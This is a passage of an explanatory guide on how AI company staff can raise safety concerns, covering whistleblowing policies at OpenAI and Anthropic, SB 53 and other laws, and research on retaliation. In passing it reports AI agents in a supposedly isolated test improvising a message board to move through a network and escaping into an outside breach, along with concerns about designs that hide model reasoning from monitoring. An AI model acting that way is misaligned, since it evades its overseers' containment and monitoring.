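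Reinterpretation is the hardest to answer because it is sometimes correct. A strange score, for example, may come from a faulty test. But finding a problem's source doesn't make it harmless. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly traced the suspicious activity to a cyber test, but the agents in that test were already using an improvised message board to move through the network.

People can also reinterpret a problem gradually. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the "normalization of deviance". Each time a shuttle came home safely with damaged O-rings, the damage seemed more acceptable. To prevent this, the lead can ask the chief executive to agree on a limit before the next result arrives. If a score of 71 might be a quirk of the test, the lead can ask whether 75 would be one too. Once they have agreed that anything above 75 would stop the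 launch, a score of 78 is much harder to explain away.

A day after getting a reply, however warm, the lead can check whether anything has changed, such as an engineer's assignment or the release checklist. If nothing has, the reply was probably what Pandolfo and colleagues call token engagement.

### The warnings that proved wrong

Boisjoly's memo is famous because Challenger was lost. Few people keep or quote memos that warned about parts that never failed, so studying past disasters makes warnings look more reliable than they are.

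Suppose employees give 200 warnings about launches in a year. Ten concern problems that would cause serious harm, and the other 190 are mistaken. Leaders deal with six of the 10 problems, and the other four cause accidents. Investigators then find four correct warnings that leaders ignored, but they have no reason to look for the six that leaders acted on or the 190 that were mistaken. Someone who studied only the accidents would think that employees' warnings are always correct, even though only one in 20 was.

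Leaders shouldn't ignore warnings just because most of them are wrong. If a check costs $50,000 and catching a serious problem avoids a $20 million loss, checking every warning saves money on average as long as more than one in 400 is right.

Cost of checking every warning = 200 × $50,000 = $10 million

Cost of missing every serious problem = 10 × $20 million = $200 million

Checking every warning is worthwhile if the checks catch most of the serious problems, but postponing a launch for every warning is too expensive. If each delay cost $6 million, 200 delays would cost $1.2 billion. Leaders should therefore be quick to investigate but slower to postpone, unless the company has already promised to hold the launch, as in section 4.2.

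The OpenAI case needs the same caution. Reporters looked for earlier warnings after the breach, and the public accounts don't show how many similar alerts the on-call staff had rightly dismissed. A broad warning about poor monitoring also fits many possible failures, so it can seem more prophetic afterwards than it was. Boisjoly's warning was more specific, because it named both the part that could fail and the consequence.

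OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is fairer to judge the response by what people knew at the time. By the end of the June investigation, responders knew that agents in a supposedly isolated test were using a shared service to communicate and move through the network. Although nobody could have known that Hugging Face would be affected next, that seems reason enough to pause the test.

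Hindsight can also make good decisions look foolish. Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will find out what harm it might have done, and some people may remember the cancellation as an overreaction. If the chief executive postpones the 22 May launch and nothing bad happens, colleagues could say that the evaluation lead overreacted too.

The lead can prepare for this by keeping a dated record of every warning, including those that turned out to be wrong. For each one, the lead should note what they expected to happen, how confident they were, and what they later learned. If the repeat test had scored 52 and revealed a fault in the first one, the lead would record that too. After ten or so entries, the chief executive would have some evidence of how often the lead is right, and the lead might discover that they worry too much about one kind of test and too little about another.

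## Using formal channels, the board and regulators

Suppose the chief executive replies to the joint letter on Thursday 14 May, saying that the launch will go ahead but naming no equivalent safeguard. The evaluation lead has eight days left and has already made the request informally to the people who could change the decision. The lead can still make a formal report to the company's compliance team, the board or a government authority.

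A formal report gives someone other than the chief executive the job of responding. The lead also gives up some control over the matter, because a reviewer decides whom to interview and how to describe the problem.

| Step | What the lead gains | What the lead gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Written request to the chief executive | Speed and a dated record | Most of the benefit of reporting anonymously later |
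| Informal question to whoever handles reports | An expert reading of the rule before accusing anyone | Probably a tracked case |
| Formal report under the lead's own name | A tracked case with someone responsible for it | Control over who hears about it |
| Anonymous report | Some protection from blame | The credibility of a known expert |
| Report that reaches the board | Listeners who can overrule the chief executive | Probably some of the chief executive's goodwill |
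| Report to a regulator | An authority outside the company | Speed, and any say in what happens next |
| Going to the press | Public pressure | Explicit legal protection in California |

The lead can skip steps or take several at once. How well each step protects the lead depends on the employer and on where the lead works.

### OpenAI's policy

The policy OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors. It separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, including intentionally violating policies on AI safety. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's first example is "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework".

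A breach of the framework could therefore fall into either category, and OpenAI handles the two quite differently. It aims to reply to a misconduct report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days.

When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or it may take the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and the company sets no deadline for finishing it.

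The difference is reasonable, because colleagues can disagree about a risk without anyone having done wrong. But the chief executive was the right person to decide on the launch and had enough information, with the test scores, the engineer's estimate and the text of section 4.2. Under a process like this, a reviewer could therefore close the case without settling whether the decision broke the framework. The lead could write, "I'm reporting this as an intentional violation of section 4.2. If you treat it as a safety concern instead, please tell me why."

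OpenAI prefers that staff first raise safety concerns in normal discussion, but they can go to Compliance at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance can send questions through the line without learning who made the report, and OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify that person.

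The policy bans retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, including subtle retaliation such as isolating them. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief, so the lead should still be protected if they make an honest mistake. Staff may also report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. That list does not include journalists, and OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

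AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at these companies. It had made 13 recommendations about OpenAI's earlier three-page policy and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them. However, the policy has no appeal process, and staff who disagree with an outcome have no direct route to the board's committee. AIWI also doubts that the promise against retaliation gives employees any protection they could enforce in court beyond what the law already guarantees.

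### Anthropic, and the companies that publish nothing

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, the December 2025 version covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Employees could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside platform, and their reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president.

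Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is useful for someone like the evaluation lead, who may be unsure whether a limited preview counts as a release and would rather find out before accusing a colleague.

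The officer who receives reports under the December arrangement also interprets the scaling policy and shares the final say on risk assessments. Someone who thinks the officer was wrong to approve a launch should say so in the first line of the report, so that it goes to someone else.

A channel for reporting breaches also covers only what the company has promised. When Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with weaker wording, employees could no longer report a failure to pause as a breach of that commitment. An OpenAI employee who thought a model was too dangerous to continue with could still report the danger as a safety concern.

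In January, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. In late 2025, Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish theirs, but neither answered (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). The companies may have good internal policies, but job applicants can't compare them and outside experts can't point out the gaps.

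### What California protects

Under a general California statute older than SB 53, any employee can report a violation of the law to a government agency or to a manager with authority over them. SB 53 made this more useful for safety staff. Large developers must now follow the frameworks they publish under it, so breaking one is a violation any employee can report, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

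SB 53 also protects people who report a danger when nobody has broken a law, but only if they are "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI expects that most staff who work on AI safety count, although a court may have to decide. The evaluation lead very probably counts, but a release manager might not. Contractors and outside evaluators fall outside both rules, even though AI companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses.

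The danger has to be very large. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* gives the statutory definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
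- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The lead's protection therefore depends partly on what the missing safeguard would do. The danger could qualify if the safeguard would stop the model from helping people make a biological weapon, but it doesn't qualify if the safeguard would stop human criminals from directing the model in cyberattacks, however large.

Protection also depends on who receives the concern. Under the text of SB 53 on FindLaw, a covered employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The lead's written request to the chief executive may therefore already be a protected disclosure, but a complaint to a friend in marketing would not be. "Federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and the law does not explicitly protect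 anyone who goes public.

SB 53 protects disclosing information that shows a developer "has violated" the law, but on 14 May the company has only announced a launch that would violate it. The lead should ask a lawyer whether a warning about a planned violation counts. A report about danger avoids this problem, because a plan can be dangerous before it is carried out.

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It may withhold a report from an officer or director accused in it, but this rule doesn't require it to.

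AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with these duties and found no promise of monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do both in practice. The law applies whatever the policy contains, so an employee there can ask for the monthly update.

SB 53 makes it easier for employees to win a lawsuit if a company punishes them for a protected report. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and in deciding whether to do so it must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from speaking up. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a company has more reason to worry about the employee's lawsuit.

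### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It protects contractors and covers dangers that break no law, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. In September 2026, the state's attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)).

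Kodama and Chen explain that, from August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection when they report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive also covers former employees, job applicants and contractors. It can protect people who go to the press, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, opened a secure online reporting tool in November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could use it too, but the Directive probably wouldn't protect someone with a Californian contract. If the employer signed the EU's Code of Practice, the researcher would be relying on the company's promise not to punish anyone for giving authorities information about systemic risks.

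No federal law in the United States fills the gaps. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the bill would protect private employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken a law. They give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might escape a test and warned the government before the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Koch founded AIWI and is campaigning for stronger rules, but the gap he and his colleagues describe matches the one in the California statute.

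According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month, two of its sponsors proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the Act in mid-October.

### When the company breaks only a voluntary promise

Few laws protect an employee who reports that the company has broken a framework it wasn't legally bound to follow.

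| Rule or policy | Who can use it | Who falls outside | Does it cover a lawful breach of a voluntary framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's rule on danger | California employees who manage critical safety risks | Other staff, contractors, outside evaluators | Only if the breach creates a catastrophic risk |
| California's general law | All California employees | Contractors, outside evaluators | No |
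| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | People working under other states' laws | Yes, if it creates a substantial and specific danger |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | People whose work falls under EU law | Most staff on US contracts | No, unless it also breaches EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Nobody yet | Everyone, until Congress passes it | It would, if the danger were substantial and specific |
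| OpenAI's policy | Everyone who works for OpenAI | Outsiders, except where EU law adds them | Yes, but mainly as a company promise |
| Anthropic's policy | Employees and board members, and apparently some research partners | Most other outsiders | Yes, for the Responsible Scaling Policy, but mainly as a company promise |

Suppose an OpenAI employee finds that a launch would breach the Preparedness Framework but not the separate framework that OpenAI published for California. The employee can report this inside OpenAI and name the clause. If the employee reports only the broken clause to the attorney general, California law may offer no protection, because the company has broken no law. The law may apply if OpenAI has publicly claimed to be following the clause, because a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation.

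The lead should therefore describe the danger as well as the breach, and mention any public statement that the launch would make false. If a lawyer later decides that section 4.2 is voluntary, the rest of the report may still qualify.

### Whether internal reporting works

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

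CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. Companies that used their internal whistleblowing systems more actively by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits in the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

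These results are evidence against what many executives probably fear, that a rise in reports means the company is getting worse. If reports only reflected the number of problems, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. Companies with active internal systems also showed no sign of having more reports made to regulators.

But these findings do not prove that reports prevent lawsuits. If 100 well-run companies had 50 reports and two lawsuits each, and 100 badly run companies had 20 reports and four lawsuits each, more reports would go with fewer lawsuits even if nobody had ever acted on a report. Something like this may have happened, because the companies that used their reporting systems most were more profitable, and those with weak governance used them less. Stubben and Welch controlled for related differences between companies, but managers' willingness to listen is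 hard to measure.

Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination accounted for 54.9 percent of the reports, and workplace safety for another 8.1 percent. A manager who handles harassment complaints well may still not know what to do with a test score of 71. Soltes adds in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that little is known, beyond anecdotes, about whether such hotlines work.

A channel also can't help if staff don't use it. In interviews that the AI Whistleblower Initiative described in 2025, many current and former employees of leading AI companies did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected reporting to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. People interviewed by Milliken and colleagues had a similar fear of being labelled troublemakers.

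The initiative gave no figures for how common these views were, and people who talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more distrustful than their colleagues. The interviews also took place before SB 53 took effect. The law now requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, so more of them should know that a channel exists, though they may still not trust it. Transformer reports that one AI company, which AIWI's founder would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist demand over its campaign for published policies.

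Some advocates advise insiders to avoid internal channels altogether. AIWI cites the National Whistleblower Center's advice to be especially wary when a company's lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. Reporting only internally can also leave someone without legal protection. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the protections in Dodd-Frank, a law on financial misconduct, do not cover someone who has not reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This could affect an employee of a listed AI company who thinks the company is misleading investors about safety.

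For the launch concern, though, the lead needs someone who can stop a release within eight days, and only people who work for the company or sit on its board can do that. The advice is a better reason to see an independent lawyer before going to Compliance than to avoid Compliance.

### The launch concern, from 14 May

The lead should call a whistleblower lawyer on Thursday morning. Many such lawyers offer a free first consultation, and Kodama and Chen recommend talking to one before using even an internal channel. The lawyer needs to know where the lead works, what the contract contains, and whether section 4.2 appears in the framework the company published for regulators.

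Reporting anonymously would do little to protect the lead, who has already written to the chief executive about section 4.2 and is one of the few people who have seen the test results. SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify who made a report. Anonymity would better protect an engineer who has never spoken up and who knows, for example, that someone changed the test settings.

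The lead can then send Compliance a report that afternoon:

> I am reporting a planned violation of section 4.2 of our safety framework. The model scored 71 and 70 against a limit of 60. The required safeguard is unfinished, and nobody has named an equivalent under section 4.5. The chief executive decided today to launch on 22 May anyway. Without the safeguard, the model could give people expert help with a biological weapon. Please tell me by noon tomorrow who will review this and whether that person can hold the launch. Because the report concerns the chief executive's decision, please also send it to the board's safety committee before Tuesday's launch review.

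The sentence about a biological weapon belongs there only if the test measured that danger. Without a request for speed, the report would probably follow the normal timetable. The dates below assume that the invented company follows OpenAI's timetable for misconduct reports and the duties in SB 53.

| What happens | Latest date | Compared with the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance acknowledges the report | Mon 18 May | 4 days before |
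| Compliance gives its 30-day update | Sat 13 June | 22 days after |
| The lead gets the monthly update under SB 53 | About 14 June | 23 days after |
| Officers and directors see the report under SB 53 | Mid-August | About 12 weeks after |

Compliance could meet every deadline and still do nothing before the launch. The lead would have been wiser to contact Compliance on Friday 8 May, right after the first refusal, while still looking for allies.

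If by Monday 18 May Compliance hasn't named anyone who can delay the launch, the lead can ask the company secretary, who usually handles the board's papers, to pass the report to the chair of the safety committee. The lead should check with the lawyer first. A director is more likely to act on a single question, such as "Has the board accepted the risk of launching without this safeguard?"

The lead could also report to California's attorney general before the launch. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Four days is also very little time for any government office. If the lead waits until 22 May, the violation will be easier to show, but customers will already have the model. For a danger as serious as a biological weapon, it makes more sense to report early and add the violation later if it happens.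 The attorney general must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Until then, employees have little evidence of what such a report achieves.

The release manager may be able to do more in the time left than any of these authorities, by refusing to confirm compliance with section 4.2. OpenAI's policy also bans retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct, and a similar rule at the invented company would protect the release manager. The lead can mention the refusal in the same report to Compliance and ask them to make sure nobody else signs instead.

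## Risks to the person who speaks and how to reduce them

By Monday 18 May, the evaluation lead has asked the chief executive to hold the launch, asked again with two colleagues, and reported the decision to Compliance under their own name. Any of these steps could have annoyed someone who influences the lead's pay, projects or future at the company.

### Ordinary suggestions and unwelcome warnings

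In the pooled studies that Bashshur and Oc reviewed, people who spoke up more also got better performance ratings. But most research on employee voice concerns suggestions for improving ordinary work. An evaluation lead who proposes a faster way to run tests can probably expect a similar response, but one who tells the chief executive not to launch can't.

Elizabeth McClean and colleagues compared suggestions with warnings in *The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018). They studied teams of cadets at the US Military Academy, then ran an experiment in which working adults listened to a colleague speak up in a sales meeting. Men who suggested improvements gained status among their teammates and were more likely to emerge as leaders. Women who suggested improvements did not, and neither men nor women benefited from pointing out problems.

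In these results, people who gave warnings didn't gain status, but that doesn't show that a warning damages a career. The results suggest that the lead shouldn't expect admiration for raising section 4.2, and that a woman in the job may get less credit than a man even for ordinary suggestions. A military academy is an unusual workplace, but the experiment found the same pattern in a quite different setting.

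One person's reaction can also affect how others see the speaker. Nieberle and Fladerer describe a manager who feels threatened and rejects a suggestion, which lowers the speaker's standing among coworkers. A coworker's admiration for someone who speaks up can also raise that person's standing with others. If the chief executive sighs "we've been through this" at the launch review, the remark could harm the lead more than the refusal did, because twenty colleagues will have heard it.

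Nieberle and Fladerer also find that researchers are often vague about who heard the speaker and who rated them. An average can therefore hide a case where the boss resents the lead but the team respects them. Challenging superiors on their own decisions seems especially risky, as it was for the restaurant managers in Burris's survey. The lead has warned about a decision the chief executive made personally, so the averages for everyday suggestions probably understate the risk.

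### How often organisations retaliate

Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, in *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005). They concluded that the best predictors of retaliation might be situational, such as whether superiors support the whistleblower, rather than personal traits. This is mildly encouraging, because the lead can do more about a boss's support than about their own age or personality. However, the results are correlations, and superiors may support the people whose reports threaten them least.

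Estimates of how often retaliation happens vary widely. In a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, 79 percent of Americans who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017.

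A rise that steep in three years probably doesn't reflect employers' behavior alone. People may have changed what they counted as retaliation, or different people may have answered. Both surveys also rely on the employee's own view of why something happened. An employee may wrongly blame a missed promotion on having made a report, or may never learn that the report was the reason.

These rates greatly change the earlier calculation, in which the lead put the chance of action at 10 percent, the value of action at 100 and the personal harm from retaliation at 30. If the chance of retaliation is one in three, the value of speaking falls from +4 to 0. If it is 79 percent, the value of speaking falls to about −14. But such surveys usually count being left out of meetings as well as being fired, so a lead who uses the higher rate should also use a lower average harm. With a harm of 10 instead of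 30, the value of speaking at 79 percent is about +2.

### Whether internal reporting is the dangerous option

AIWI warns insiders that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and that reporting internally may increase their personal risk. It credits the figure to research by "Kohn et al.", probably Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer who co-founded the National Whistleblower Center. AIWI doesn't give the number of cases or the years they cover, so the figure is hard to check.

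Even if the figure is right, it is a share of cases, not a measure of how risky it is to report internally. Nearly everyone who reports a problem does so internally first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if reporting internally were the safer choice. In a 2010 study by the National Whistleblower Center itself, about 90 percent of employees who brought fraud lawsuits on the US government's behalf had first raised the matter internally.

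Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem, and going outside is twice as risky as staying inside:

| | Report internally | Report externally |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 950 | 50 |
| Employees who suffer retaliation | 95 | 10 |
| Risk for each employee | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all retaliation cases | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Internal reporters make up over 90 percent of the cases here but face half the risk. To compare the two options, the lead would need to know how many people chose each one without being harmed, and court records don't include them. The records also leave out anyone who settled privately, never sued or had no legal protection.

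A 1998 study by Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus points the other way from AIWI's warning. It compared 33 cases of employees who had lost their jobs after blowing the whistle. Those who had gone outside the organisation were more likely to bring about change than those who had reported internally, but they suffered more extensive retaliation. Since everyone in the sample had already lost a job, the lead can't use this study to estimate the rate of risk either.

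### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company and the researchers largely disagree about why.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and on an effort to get AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

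The inquiry reportedly began after a 1 September news article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The design was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report. Security staff called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

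OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. OpenAI had let Redwood and METR examine internal records of the breach, but permission to discuss that investigation would not automatically cover model designs.

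OpenAI first said publicly that the three researchers it dismissed had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October, it repeated that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out".

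Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny being the source of the article, which they say undermined their work on keeping models monitorable. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also gave separate accounts on social media of what OpenAI had told them.

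| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | His messages, and the policy in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared intellectual property | The documents he shared, and any approvals |
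| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported opening the email by accident within minutes | Her requests to IT and the email system's access logs |

### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has not said publicly which documents or messages broke which rules. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. An employer can have good reasons to withhold such details, including the employees' privacy, possible lawsuits and the secrecy of whatever they may have shared. But privacy doesn't explain why Korbak, as he says, also received no details and nothing in writing.

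The main disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the investigation had no precedent and the company was making up the rules as it went. Both could be partly right. A company might have a clear rule against sharing model designs and an unclear one about how to talk to an invited investigator, and the public can't tell which kind of rule OpenAI thinks the researchers broke.

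Other facts support each side, but they don't settle the matter. The researchers count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers of the July letter on pacing AI development, so worry about safety was common there and can't by itself explain why OpenAI dismissed these three. OpenAI also had reason to be alert to leaks, since authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. On the other hand, Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety organisations, which was part of their work.

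People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide wrongdoing, so using them doesn't settle whether someone did anything wrong. Whatever the reason, they can destroy evidence of what someone did or did not share.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI's chief executive to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers' own letter mostly describes collaboration that they considered part of their jobs. The difference could matter in court, because whistleblower laws protect certain reports, not all contact with outsiders.

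### The reported chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals and the rumours that followed had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

OpenAI replied that it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping its promise to admit outside evaluators and supporting open discussion with the wider safety field. In an internal memo the company gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

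There is no public survey of OpenAI staff from before and after the dismissals, so the evidence for a chilling effect comes mainly from the statements of three people who had just lost their jobs. The effect is still plausible, because Morrison and Milliken's example of the dissenter who missed a promotion shows how such a story can discourage people from speaking up, whatever the real reason the promotion was denied.

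Secrecy could make the effect worse even if OpenAI acted fairly. If staff knew that a colleague had lost their job for sending a model design to an outsider, they could avoid doing that and keep talking to evaluators, but if they know only that the case involved sensitive information, their safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether. The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with external safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could enforce them without seeming to punish dissent.

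### Precautions and the reasons for them

None of the studies above tested whether a particular precaution prevents retaliation. Some precautions are based on how the law works, some on past disputes, and others only on prudence.

| Precaution | Reason | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Win the boss's support early | Superiors' support goes with less retaliation | Research, though not proof of cause |
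| Keep a dated record within company rules | It can show that the concern came before the punishment | How retaliation claims work |
| Get written permission for outside contact | It shows what the company allowed | Disputed cases at OpenAI |
| Give up access that is no longer needed | It prevents accidental breaches | One disputed case and ordinary security practice |
| Keep the concern separate from other disputes | It makes the lead's motives harder to question | Prudence only |
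| Take legal advice before disclosing anything | Protection depends on the recipient, the content and the place | The text of the laws |

The record should list what the lead said, to whom, on what date and what the answer was. An entry might read, "8 May, 4.10 pm: chief executive replied by email that the launch will go ahead as planned." A record written at the time is more convincing than a memory months later. Notes of praise and good reviews from before the lead raised the concern are also useful, in case the company later claims that the lead's work had always been poor.

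Storing the record is harder. If the lead forwards test results to a personal email account, the company will have a genuine reason to fire the lead. If everything stays on a work laptop, the lead could lose access to it within minutes, as Korbak might have when a guard took his badge and walked him out. The usual compromise is to leave company documents where they are and ask a lawyer whether the lead may keep a private list of dates and names that contains no confidential information.

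Permission for outside contact should cover the subject as well as the person. Balesni understood that senior people supported his work with other companies, but an understanding is difficult to prove once those people disagree or stay silent. The lead could write to whoever controls the information:

> Please confirm that I may discuss the misuse test and both scores with our two outside evaluators until 30 June, using the company's shared channel. I won't discuss the model's design. Please tell me if anything else is off limits.

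Removing confidential details without checking with the company first may not be enough. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, as related in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had removed the confidential parts of a brainstorming document before sharing it with outside researchers, and OpenAI objected to a line about planning for advanced AI in 2027 or 2028. He and the company evidently disagreed about what was confidential, and asking first would have revealed this before he shared the document.

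Asking permission for every conversation would be slow, and Korbak and colleagues argue that safety work depends on close contact with outside experts. A standing permission like the one above avoids most of the delay. The lead doesn't need the company's permission to consult a lawyer or make a legally protected report to a regulator, and asking could reveal the report.

Wang's case shows why one request to IT may not be enough to get access removed. The lead should check a day or two later that the access has gone and, if it hasn't, write to the security team as well. In the meantime, the lead can hide the shared mailbox if the software allows it. Someone who has just criticised the chief executive would find it especially hard to explain opening the chief executive's email, even by accident.

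Other disputes can make it hard for outsiders to judge why someone lost a job. KFGO, an American radio station, reports that OpenAI fired a safety executive after she opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell from this who was right. A lead who is also contesting a pay decision should send that complaint separately from the message about section 4.2. This can't prevent a false accusation, but it gives leaders one less reason to treat the safety concern as a bargaining tool.

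A lawyer is most useful before the lead discloses anything, because the lead can still choose a protected recipient. AIWI recommends reviewing confidentiality agreements, the employment contract, severance terms and any clause that lets the company take back shares. Such a clause could matter more than the salary to someone with most of their savings in company stock.

Retaliation may come well after the launch, perhaps as a poor review or a transfer to a less important project. Under OpenAI's policy, the company follows up 30 to 45 days after closing a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment, but an annual review could be months later. The lead should therefore keep adding to the record until at least the next review, and ask for written reasons if their duties change.

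## Judging whether a company listens to safety concerns

The evaluation lead knows how the company answered one concern, but a board member, auditor, regulator or job applicant has to judge how it treats concerns in general. The easiest figure to get is often the number of employee reports, which is hard to interpret because a company with few reports may have few problems or many employees who keep quiet about them.

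### Why a low count can be a bad sign

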